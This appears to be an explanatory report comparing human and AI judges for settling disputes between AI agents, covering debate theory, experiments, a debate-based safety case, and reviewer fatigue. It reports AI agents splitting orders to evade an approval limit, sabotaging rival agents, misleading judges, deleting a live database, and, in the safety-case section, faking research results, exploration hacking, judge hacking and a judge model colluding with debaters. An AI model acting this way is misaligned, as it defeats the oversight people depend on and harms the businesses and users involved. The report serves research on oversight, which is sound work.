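# Human and AI judges for disputes between AI agents

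## How a disagreement between AI agents is put to a judge

An AI agent is a program built around a language model. Besides writing text, it takes actions such as running code, changing databases, sending messages and placing orders. Many systems now divide a task among several agents. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, describes a code-review system in which a lead agent hands out separate checks for security holes, missing tests, style and fit with the rest of the program. An agent that handles one part of a system's task is called a sub-agent, as is an agent that represents one aim or value within the system, such as low cost or privacy.

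When sub-agents disagree, the system still has to act. One way to settle the disagreement is to have the sub-agents argue their sides to a judge, who reads the arguments and decides which side prevails. The judge can be a person or an AI judge, which is a language model, often weaker than the models arguing. Which of them should judge, and whether either is good enough at it, depends a good deal on the kind of dispute and the consequences of the decision.

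### Where the conflicts come from

Some conflicts arise because agents have different information. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers the simplest case, in which two agents write incompatible values into the same entry of a shared memory. For example, one agent may have read that an account is closed and the other that it is open.

Designers create other conflicts by giving agents aims that clash. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical retailer with one agent that must keep products in stock and another that must limit the cash tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent raises its orders, and the cash agent delays them. The stock agent then marks everything "critical", the cash agent demands the finance chief's approval for anything above $10,000, and the stock agent starts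 splitting its purchases into orders of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company's profits disappear.

That story is hypothetical, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports sabotage among real Claude agents. An article in the trade publication Machine, *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026), describes one experiment in detail. Several agents on one computer system had orders to rewrite the same program in different programming languages, and none knew at the start that the others existed. They concluded that their rivals were interfering on purpose, and within four hours of noticing one another they were fighting.

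Agents can also disagree because their instructions, or the people they represent, have conflicting values. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) sets up 25 pairs of agents with opposed instructions, such as to decide on data alone or to put speed above everything. In *Trilemma* (2026), personal agents staff a project on behalf of four employees whose private preferences conflict. Some of those agents gave misleading reasons for their positions, so a judge who sees only the agents' arguments could be deceived.

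Most conflicts never need a judge. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) recorded 8,511 conflicts across seven models, nearly all about which agent should take which goal. Five of the models settled more than 90% of their conflicts in the first round, without argument. Two Llama models settled only 70.7% and 60.6% that way, and the system fell back on a random draw for 9.3% and 16.3% of their conflicts, respectively. A fixed order of precedence will settle many of the rest. But some rule is needed, because without one a model may favour whoever words a demand most assertively, according to *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026).

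### The debate game

The idea of having AI systems argue before a judge goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). The paper proposed a debate game as a way for people to train AI systems whose work is too complicated to check directly, not as a way to settle disputes between agents.

1. Two agents receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
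3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent wins.
5. The reward is zero-sum. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so training pushes each to maximise its chance of winning.

An agent that argues for one side is called a debater, and the judge's decision is called the verdict. The judge's instruction might be to pick whichever debater "said the most useful true thing".

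"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents debating where someone should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure. A judge who stopped after the opening answers would not have known about the passport problem.

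Alice and Bob follow one line of objection and reply about Alaska and Bali out of a vast tree of possible ones. If both play well, the outcome of that line is evidence about the whole tree. This is why a debater who changes course loses. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii on hearing about Bali, she would have conceded that Bali beat her first answer. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language summary of the proposal, explains that a dispute too large to show to a person can narrow to simpler and simpler claims until one is simple enough to judge directly. Irving and colleagues also proved that under ideal play a limited judge could settle far harder questions this way than it could alone.

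"AI Safety via Debate" depends on the empirical hypothesis that, in a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The paper also stresses that neither debater has to lie, since debaters choose their own answers and may agree. They lose that choice when a system assigns the sides. A sub-agent assigned to speak for privacy will argue for it whether or not privacy has the better case.

### A dispute over customer records

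A debate-based runtime is a running system in which a judge settles disputes between sub-agents, and the verdict decides the next action. The term is a description, not the name of a product or standard. Suppose an online shop holds records of customers who have bought nothing for six years. Its privacy sub-agent, which removes personal data the shop no longer needs, issues a command to delete the records. Its compliance sub-agent, which makes sure the shop can account for past sales, has marked the same records for keeping. Suppose also that the law allows either course.

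The system first has to notice the conflict before either agent acts, which requires a common checkpoint for all proposed actions. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes one for power grids, where a single pipeline receives the settings that different applications request for the same generator or battery and fixes the final values. The shop's checkpoint finds two incompatible requests for one set of records and freezes both. Skipping this step can cause serious damage. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) recounts how in April 2026 a coding agent on a routine task at the car-rental platform PocketOS ran into a credential mismatch and deleted the company's live database and its backups.

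Each side then states its position. The privacy sub-agent argues that the records no longer serve their purpose, that a leak would expose people who left years ago, and that the shop can restore last month's backup if an auditor asks. The compliance sub-agent argues that the shop cannot answer a disputed charge without the records, and that nobody has tried to restore that backup.

If one debater writes after reading the other, the judge may lean towards the later speaker. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, therefore had both debaters write at the same time, in three turns of at most 100 words, and ran every debate again with the order of the arguments swapped. Longer exchanges seem to help little. In the studies Tillmann (2025) collected in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, accuracy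 often levelled off or fell after two to four rounds. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that on code and logic problems a single critique helped the judge about as much as a critique with rebuttals. Adding debaters also gives the judge more to read. When every agent talks to every other and the judge receives the whole transcript, its length grows with the square of the number of agents.

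Next the judge asks questions, including whether anyone has tested the backup. One part of the dispute, whether the backup can be restored, is technical, and the shop can settle it by restoring a copy on a spare machine. Irving and colleagues made the general point with the example of a coin flip, where debating whether the coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals it. A judge who can order the test should do so and ignore the rhetoric about backups.

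Testing the backup does not settle how much a former customer's privacy should weigh against the shop's ability to account for its past, because that is a question of values. If the backup restores cleanly, deletion barely reduces accountability, but it also does less for privacy because the shop still has a copy. If the restore fails, deletion is final, which protects privacy but harms accountability. Two judges could therefore agree on every technical fact and still reach opposite verdicts.

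After the judge decides, the system deletes the records, keeps them, or passes the dispute from an AI judge to a person, which is called escalation. For a related design, where one agent's work goes back and forth to a checker, Anthropic advises builders to cap the number of rounds and to fall back on a human or the best attempt so far when the loop stalls. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* allows its procedure to abstain and preserve both claims when the scores are close. That works for two entries in a memory, but in the shop, abstaining leaves the records where they are, which has the same effect as ruling for compliance.

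Finally, the system stores the positions, arguments, test result and verdict. *Debate-based Cooperation*, a design pattern from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, lists this record as a benefit of debate because auditors can read how the agents reached a result. It lists privacy as a drawback because agents may have to withhold sensitive information from the exchange. In an older forum proposal, *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, fresh copies of a language model criticise an agent's plans. The system keeps the proceedings for outside reviewers and asks a person for input when the estimated harm and its likelihood exceed set thresholds.

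*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a short code listing for the core of a debate system, in which agents state their positions and rebut each other before a judge agent returns a verdict. Writing such code is much easier than establishing whether the verdict should be followed.

### Acting on a verdict and training on it

Irving and colleagues designed their debate game for training. Each verdict determines the debaters' reward, and the researchers hoped that after many debates honest argument would earn the most reward. The trained agent can then answer users' questions without a debate. For agents that act in the world, they proposed one debate for each action, again only during training. They expected human time to be scarce, so their original proposal was for models trained to predict human verdicts to judge most of the debates.

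A debate-based runtime moves the debate from training to the moment of action, which changes the consequences of an error. In training, as Elasky and colleagues point out, rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas failing to reward a right one only withholds credit. In the shop, the consequences depend on what the system can undo. If it wrongly keeps something, it can delete it later, but it can't restore something it wrongly deleted.

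The move also loses some of the theory's support. In the theory, training on a zero-sum reward pushes debaters towards honesty, but a sub-agent that never trained on verdicts has only been told in its prompt to win the argument. A system could also act on a verdict and later use it as a training reward. The debaters may then learn judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of by being right.

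Little of the evidence concerns live disputes or their consequences. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that much of the research on supervising stronger AI systems aims to produce training signals. Elasky and colleagues measured how accurate a judge's verdicts would be as reward labels but did not train a model with them. Carro and colleagues also did no training. They assigned debaters true and false statements about science and technology and counted how often judges picked the true one, but the verdicts had no further effect. The power-grid study does simulate live conflict over real kinds of equipment, but its agents negotiate, and no judge picks a winner. Applying any of these results to a running system therefore requires a further inference, and a larger one for value questions, which have no answer key.

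### Votes and forced agreement

A judge is one of three usual ways to end a debate between agents, according to Tillmann. The others are a majority vote and consensus, where the agents continue until nobody disagrees. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) describes three consensus rules, which require agreement from more than half the agents, more than two thirds, or all of them. It also describes four voting rules, which let each agent cast one vote, rank the options, approve as many options as it likes, or spread 25 points among them.

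The shop's dispute has two parties, so a vote between them would end one to one. The designers could add voters, but three more copies of the same model would make mostly the same mistakes, and nobody has explained why a majority of programs should decide what a former customer is owed. Voting suits questions with a right answer that many agents can attempt independently. A judge ends the dispute clearly and gives a reason. Tillmann reviews a study by Xiong and colleagues (2023) in which agents that failed to agree had their disagreement settled by either a vote or a judge, and the judge did better. But when one judge decides every case, a flaw in that judge affects every verdict. Known flaws in AI judges include a preference for longer answers and for answers in a particular position.

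Consensus allows the parties to reach an outcome that neither proposed, which a judge limited to picking a winner could not choose. Poudel and colleagues set an agent that minimised cost against one that preserved reserves for emergencies. At the evening hour they tested, the cost agent asked for 0.6 megawatts of diesel generation and for the batteries to discharge, while the reserve agent asked for no diesel and for the batteries to charge. In one illustrative trial, direct negotiation took five rounds to reach a compromise of no diesel and a modest discharge, while a mediator needed nine. A fixed formula, which gave more weight to whichever agent had moved further towards the middle, found no agreement in ten rounds because the reserve agent refused to go from charging to discharging, so the system imposed the last weighted average. Over 20 trials, all three methods produced similar outcomes.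 In the shop, the equivalent might be to remove the names from the records and keep the sums.

Forcing agreement can also make agents agree on something false. *L-MAD* (2026) found that in legal reasoning, consensus generally beat voting for models of 30 billion parameters or more. Voting clearly won for models of around 8 billion, which tended to adopt the first or dominant line of reasoning even when it was badly flawed. In one comparison in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), Llama-3.1 was 47.2% accurate whether the debate stopped at an early majority or held out for unanimity. Panels of judges have the same problem as debaters. Carro and colleagues gave three copies of one model conflicting beliefs and made them agree on a verdict after a debate, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority gave way 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1%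 for judges in the majority.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between arguing to a judge and working towards agreement. It uses 620 expert-level exam questions on which two strong models disagreed without being told to and exactly one was right. When the models defended fixed positions before a weak AI judge, the judge was right 49.2% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two answers. When the models could instead look for the source of their disagreement and change their minds, the figure was 62.1%.

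The other results complicate this apparent defeat for debate. A judge who read two independent arguments, with no exchange between the models, scored 57.0%, so the debate itself seems to have done harm. Always siding with the stronger model of each pair would have scored 64.6%, higher than every method, though a judge would have to know which model that was. In the collaborative version, the judge had little effect because the models agreed in at least 96% of cases and the judge accepted their agreement in all but two. When the models agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, there was no effective check to catch it. A system that relies on consensus therefore has to trust its agents. Debate depends instead on a trustworthy judge, and it came out slightly ahead when the judges were stronger.

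### Consultancy and the information gap

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer without an opponent and the judge may question it. In the shop, the judge would hear only the privacy sub-agent. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) follows the common design, in which the consultant defends a randomly chosen answer that is correct half the time. This is meant to make the comparison fair to debate, which always has one debater defending the wrong answer.

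The design can make consultancy look worse than it is, because it forces the consultant to argue for falsehoods half the time, which a deployed assistant would not ordinarily do. Elasky and colleagues therefore used open consultancy, where the model defends the answer it reached. A claim that debate "beats consultancy" is less informative if it doesn't specify which version was used.

An information gap is a setup in which debaters can see material, such as a source text, that the judge cannot. It began as a workaround in 2018, when there were few tasks on which AI systems outclassed people. Irving and colleagues instead gave the debaters more information than the judge, as a substitute for better reasoning. In their experiment, two programs saw a whole handwritten digit, while the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge named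 the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Later experiments with text let debaters quote from a passage hidden from the judge.

Debate tends to look good under these conditions, but Elasky and colleagues note that its advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage. Some of the benefit therefore comes from debaters supplying evidence rather than from the judge reasoning better. Jiang and colleagues call this information gap a poor stand-in for a gap in ability, since a judge with every document can still fall for an argument too sophisticated to see through. Instead of an information gap, Carro and colleagues used a stronger model for the debaters than for the AI judges.

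Both kinds of gap can occur in the shop. The sub-agents have read the backup logs and the judge has not, but they can close that gap quickly by quoting passages that the judge can check against the logs. Quotation will not be enough if the logs show a fault that only a database engineer would recognise. No log records how much a former customer's privacy should count against an auditor's question, so experiments with hidden passages are relevant to whether the backup works but hardly relevant to what the shop should then do.

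## The case for keeping a human as judge

The case for a human judge starts with disputes about values, because the values at stake belong to people. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) describe the goal as building AI systems that reliably do what people want. Nobody can write down what people want as a set of rules. People can often judge a particular case without being able to state the principle behind their judgement, and they cannot cleanly separate their values from their beliefs about the world. People's own judgements are therefore the most important data. An AI judge trained on those judgements can at best approximate them well, and someone has to keep comparing its decisions with people's judgements to find out whether it still does.

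This view allows for people's first reactions to be wrong. Irving and Askell expect biases, missing expertise and limited thinking time to distort many answers. They want the answer a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time and their biases pointed out, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They concede that the idea may not be well defined for actual people. Debate is supposed to move the judge toward that answer. For example, the shop's judge chooses between "delete" and "keep" after learning that nobody has ever restored this backup.

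Where people still disagree after reflection, Irving and Askell would have the system choose something reasonable on every view, or do nothing while people deliberate. In the shop, that would mean keeping the records for now.

Bowman (2023), in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, argues that if people are going to rely on an AI's answer, the reasons for it should end in something a person fully understood. This is a reason to keep a human judge for factual questions too. Bowman's judge can therefore give a verdict of 50-50 when one debater argued better but never made a complete case. Bowman accepts that many debates will go unresolved, as long as the judge is right about those that do resolve. A debate-based runtime can copy this only if it has a safe default for unresolved debates.

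### Judging an argument and producing an answer

Keeping a human as judge helps only if people can judge the work of systems that know more than they do. The argument that they can is that evaluating something can be easier than doing it. Irving and colleagues use the board game Go as an example. A novice can't tell whether a strong program's move is good, but if a second copy of the program plays against it to the end of the game, the novice can count the score.

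A person can demonstrate some tasks. There are others a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. In a third group, the results have flaws too subtle for a person to notice, so a second AI has to point them out. The second AI may be wrong about a flaw, in which case the first can answer, and the two continue until the dispute reaches something the human judge can assess.

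Irving and colleagues' hardest example is a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow their dispute to one inference. They agree that free functors are left adjoints of forgetful functors, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, but they disagree about whether it follows that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of a functor can see that it does. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and it should, because the judge has checked only the form of the inference and a debater could still hide a mistake in a word the judge does not understand.

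Irving and Askell thought debate might amplify a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. It would improve the verdicts of a biased judge who is willing to correct a bias once someone exposes it, but worsen those of a judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed, because the debaters would learn to confirm it. There might be a threshold of ability between these two kinds of judge, and they did not know which side of it most people are on. They hoped to find or train "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur forecasters who outdid many professionals at predicting world events and improved with practice. The case for a human judge may therefore apply only to some people.

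### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues made the argument precise by replacing the person with a computer program, H, that takes a question and a debate as input and outputs true or false. H must run in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. H can decide harder questions when the debate is longer.

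| Statements in the debate | What H's verdict establishes | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) is true | P |
| One, by Alice | There is an x that makes H(q, x) true | NP |
| Two, by Alice then Bob | There is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) is true | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | There is an x₀ such that, for every x₁, there is an x₂ … that makes H true | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on turns is one example. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate of polynomially many steps, gives the right answer. The short proof uses an earlier result that any PSPACE question can take the form in the table's last row, so Alice chooses the "there is" values, Bob chooses the "for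 every" values, and H does the check at the end.

Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can settle a dispute. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. If she truthfully says there are four up to 7, she must claim three from 8 to 15, where there are only two. Bob picks that half. Alice now claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob picks 12 to 15. After two more splits, Alice is claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge shows that it isn't by dividing it by three. A range of about a trillion numbers would need 40 splits instead of four, but the judge would still only have to check whether one number is prime.

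The theorem depends on several assumptions, and a human judge in a real dispute strains all of them.

- Both debaters play optimally, with unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half contains the lie. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point out that finding a false subclaim can take much more computation than making it up.
- The debaters compete on equal terms. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, add that one of them has to be truthful, and they find this the most worrying requirement.
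- The judge applies H without error. H never tires and never warms to a confident tone.
- The question has an answer that H's last check can settle. "Delete or keep?" qualifies only if somebody has already fixed what counts as the right choice.
- Chance plays no part. In a simulation with random events, Alice could choose each event so that every step looked plausible and the final outcome was wildly improbable.
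- The judge can sit through polynomially many steps, which may be far more than a person would tolerate.

Irving and colleagues called the complexity results "analogies only" and left the question of whether people are good enough judges to experiment.

A 1992 theorem shows that a single AI can prove any PSPACE statement to a weak checker, but the method requires a full mathematical description of the computation. Human judgement is a black box, because a protocol can put questions to a person but cannot inspect how the person arrives at the answers. The theorem for debate, which uses two AIs, still holds when a computation consults a black box, but the 1992 theorem does not. Chen and colleagues found that one AI is sometimes enough. If the final result would stay the same despite errors in a small fraction of the human judgements, the AI can present its work and the checker can sample it,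 so someone who doubts debate can still want a person to judge. For a tolerance of 1%, one of their protocols needs on the order of 100 human judgements, however many the full task contains.

### The digit experiment

The theorem's only experimental support in 2018 was the digit game, in which debate raised a classifier's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2% with four visible pixels and from 59.4% to 88.9% with six. The experiment had no human judge and no language. Irving and colleagues did not train the debaters, which were search programs that tried out 10,000 continuations per move with full access to the judge.

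When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and could win with any wrong answer from the judge, accuracy fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. This is a reason to make sub-agents commit to a position before they argue. The successful lies also clustered on the digits 8 and 9. Debaters could reveal only pixels with ink in them, so an honest debater could not use the evidence it needed, such as the blank space where an 8 would have had a stroke.

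Irving and colleagues also tried a game with people in every role, in which the judge had to decide whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The honest player usually won, but the games were informal. Irving and Askell later noticed that a judge could spoil the test by asking each player to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. A human liar would struggle to invent details that quickly, but an AI might not.

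### Why the judge can check one leaf

The prime game is an example of recursive debate, in which the debaters split a claim into smaller claims until one is simple enough for the judge to check. The same method works on ordinary arguments. Suppose the shop's privacy sub-agent defends the claim that the shop could recover the deleted records from last month's backup. It offers this breakdown:

- The backup contains the records.
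  - The backup job covered the customer database.
  - The job finished without errors.
- The shop can read the backup.
  - The shop still has the right decryption key.
  - Nothing has damaged the file since.

The judge first has to agree that the top claim follows if everything beneath it is true. The compliance sub-agent then attacks one branch, such as the claim that the shop can read the backup, and within that branch, the claim about the key. That claim is a leaf, meaning the debate doesn't split it any further. The judge checks this claim by having someone try the key on the file.

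If the key fails, the top claim fails too, even if the other three leaves are true. If the key works, the compliance sub-agent loses, even though nobody has checked the other three. The compliance sub-agent wanted to win and could have attacked any of them, so if it chose the weakest leaf and that leaf held, the others probably hold too. A judge could easily check all four leaves, but a tree that splits in two at each of ten levels has 1,024, and the judge still checks only one.

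The reasoning fails when the challenger cannot tell which leaf is weakest. A debater may even build an argument whose flaw neither side can find, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Li and colleagues designed a protocol for a challenger who understands the structure of an argument but does not know where the error is. In their example, a claim is true if most of the papers in a field correctly support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 support her claim. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 must be false, so Bob, the challenger, has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false one by picking at random. If she claims only 50, a single false paper would overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the protocol, Alice automatically loses if her case is that fragile.

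Li and colleagues measure fragility with a number, ρ, called fractional block sensitivity. For the two-thirds majority it is about 4, and for a list of claims that must all be true it equals the length of the list. One run of a debate d levels deep catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so catching a lie 95% of the time takes about 190 runs, with one human check in each. That is far more than a single check, but far fewer than checking all 970,299 leaves of the full tree, which branches into 99 claims at each of three levels. They also proved that, up to a constant factor, no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can use fewer checks.

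### How much of a debate the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's work in bits. Take a yes-or-no function f whose input is n bits long. Its Debate Query Complexity, DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits, from the input and the transcript together, that a judge must inspect in a debate where the honest side can always force the right verdict. The transcript itself can be as long as the debaters like. Their main theorem is:

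PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }

PSPACE/poly is PSPACE plus a polynomially long "advice" text, which may depend on the input's length but not its content. It contains exactly the functions for which the amount the judge must read is O(log n), meaning at most a constant times the logarithm of the input's length n. These include every question that a polynomial-length debate can settle before a polynomial-time judge.

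The proof uses cross-examination. After the debate, Alice writes out every step of the judge's procedure for deciding the winner. Bob points to one step he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step and the two values that went into it. If the procedure is a circuit of m elementary steps, the judge reads at most log₂ m + 3 bits, rounding the logarithm up.

A 300-page transcript is roughly seven million bits. If deciding the winner from it takes a circuit of 100 million steps, Bob's pointer needs 27 bits and the check needs three, so the judge reads 30 bits, less than four characters of ordinary text. If the transcript and the circuit were both ten times larger, the judge would read 33. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit input, regardless of the problem's complexity. That is too optimistic as a general rule, because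 20 is the base-2 logarithm of a million, which is the minimum for a function that depends on every bit of its input. If the function needs a circuit of a trillion steps, their formula guarantees only that the judge reads no more than 43 bits, though that is still very little.

A person could still need all day to judge thirty bits. Each step in the theorem is a simple logical operation on two bits, which anyone can check against a table. The last step of a human dispute might be whether a clause in the shop's privacy notice covers a purchase made six years ago, and a lawyer might need an afternoon to reach that one-bit answer. The count also leaves out the work of first turning the dispute into a fixed procedure that everyone accepts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters of unlimited power. They list as open problems whether the logarithmic bound holds with realistic debaters, and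 what happens to the total when the judge has to answer questions about values.

A judge can also misunderstand what the debate is about. Irving and Askell tried a few informal debates between experts on theoretical computer science, with a layperson as judge. In the first, the layperson misread the question and sided with the liar. The honest expert never noticed, because the format allowed so little interaction. Letting the judge ask questions throughout solved the problem in the next debate, but took more of the judge's time. Some evidence suggests, however, that debates can save judges time. In an experiment that Bowman describes, with people as debaters and judges, debates were only 68% as long as consultancies, in which the judge faced a lone consultant and had to draw out every consideration by asking.

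### The UK safety case sketch

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, is the most detailed attempt to turn these ideas into an argument about a particular system. It outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. The system is a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and hands over something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

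They limit the agent to questions that involve no value judgements. This kind of argument could cover the shop's backup but not what the shop owes its former customers, which is the kind of question people have the strongest claim to judge.

The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its strategy.
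2. Near equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. At that error rate, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Debate has to make honesty the best strategy for debaters with realistic computing power. Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on every line of argument. Debate must give nearly the same answers as this procedure, and the procedure's answers must be mostly true.

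That is why the sketch requires "good human input". Humans judge the leaves of the debate, and if they judge wrongly, even a perfect debate will reproduce the error. Random mistakes should average out over many rounds of training, but systematic ones will not, since a debater can earn reward by exploiting them. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They suggest trial debates on problems with known answers, better tools for judges, and rules that let debaters block claims that people tend to misjudge.

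A reader commenting on UK AISI's online version of the sketch asked why, if human input were already good, people couldn't just supervise the AI directly instead of using debate. One of the sketch's contributors replied that an AI critic can find flaws that people would miss but can evaluate once they see them. The contributor added that the judge rules on a single subclaim instead of the whole dispute, which is quicker and probably easier. Both reasons depend on judging being easier than answering, so they will not persuade anyone who doubts that it is.

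Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make a strong safety argument from the sketch yet. The largest gap is exploration hacking, where a debater deliberately avoids trying a winning argument so that training never reinforces it. They know of no reliable way to rule this out. One critic replied to UK AISI that a full solution would require getting an AI to reveal anything it knows that people can verify, which may be about as hard as aligning it. The sketch also relies on a new debate protocol to defeat obfuscated arguments, and that protocol works only when small errors in the subclaims do not change the conclusion.

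A judge who sees only a single leaf would also not notice if a debater used one word in two senses in different branches. Some truths may not break down into steps at all, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running. The argument fails where a few errors could do great harm, because the developer could not wait for further training to correct them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that safety cases about alignment tend to justify a system once it is ready for deployment, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use the safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

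A debate can do harm even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, observe that a debater often has several winning arguments and can pick the ones that also serve a hidden aim. In their mathematical model, a debater who shades its reports slightly, within the judge's tolerance for error, can still win while conveying information about an unrelated matter, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They did not test this on people. In the shop, the privacy sub-agent could rightly win the dispute about the backup by telling only true stories of data leaks, and still leave the judge more afraid of leaks in every later dispute. That matters if the judge is there to supply human values.

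The "human" judge in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues is largely a model that simulates human judgement. A developer must therefore show that people judge debates well enough and that the simulation judges as people would. Their main worry is that the simulator might misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. They hope to show that it is incapable of this, but leave open whether that argument would work for a sufficiently capable judge model.

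## The case for handing the judge's work to AI in stages

The main argument for AI judges is that a large system may produce more disputes than people can read, and people who try to read them all judge worse. This applies even if human judgement is the best standard for settling a dispute. A staged handover tries to reserve human judgement for the disputes that need it, and lets people check the AI judge before they rely on it.

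### More disputes than people can read

Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes 1,000 agents at Anthropic that worked for 28.7 hours on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with no researcher directing them. A classifier, a model that sorts its input into categories, checked every command and file edit before it ran. People could not have done this without greatly slowing the agents.

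Those agents shared a goal, but disputes are more likely when people send their own agents into shared work. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested four everyday settings with simulated users, including a shared budget and a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone, and some agents overrode other users' requests. Anthropic thinks interactions between agents could outnumber those involving people before anyone knows how to make them go well.

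Most deployed agents still depend heavily on people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

People who receive many requests may stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and people may also think harder about one substantial question than about each of many small ones.

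Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among the routine requests. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode, the company's AI check, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so having them review commands after auto mode would have added very little.

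Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had no project of their own to protect. Unlike a debate, a permission request also has no opponent to point out the danger. The experiment is good evidence that people stop paying attention, but much weaker evidence that they judge arguments badly.

Reviewers can also disagree with one another. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, June 2026) compared three simulated reviewers' labels for 125 actions by coding agents. The reviewers were language models told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. The result shows how much a verdict can depend on appetite for risk, but it does not measure how much human reviewers disagree.

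Turan also modelled a reviewer who tires. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer is perfect up to the 25th request, catches 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th, and catches only 20% from the 65th onwards. In this model, escalating everything let 57% of dangerous actions through. The safest policy escalated 64% of actions and let 42% through. The pattern follows from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than measured, so it shows that more human review can make a system less safe, not how often it does.

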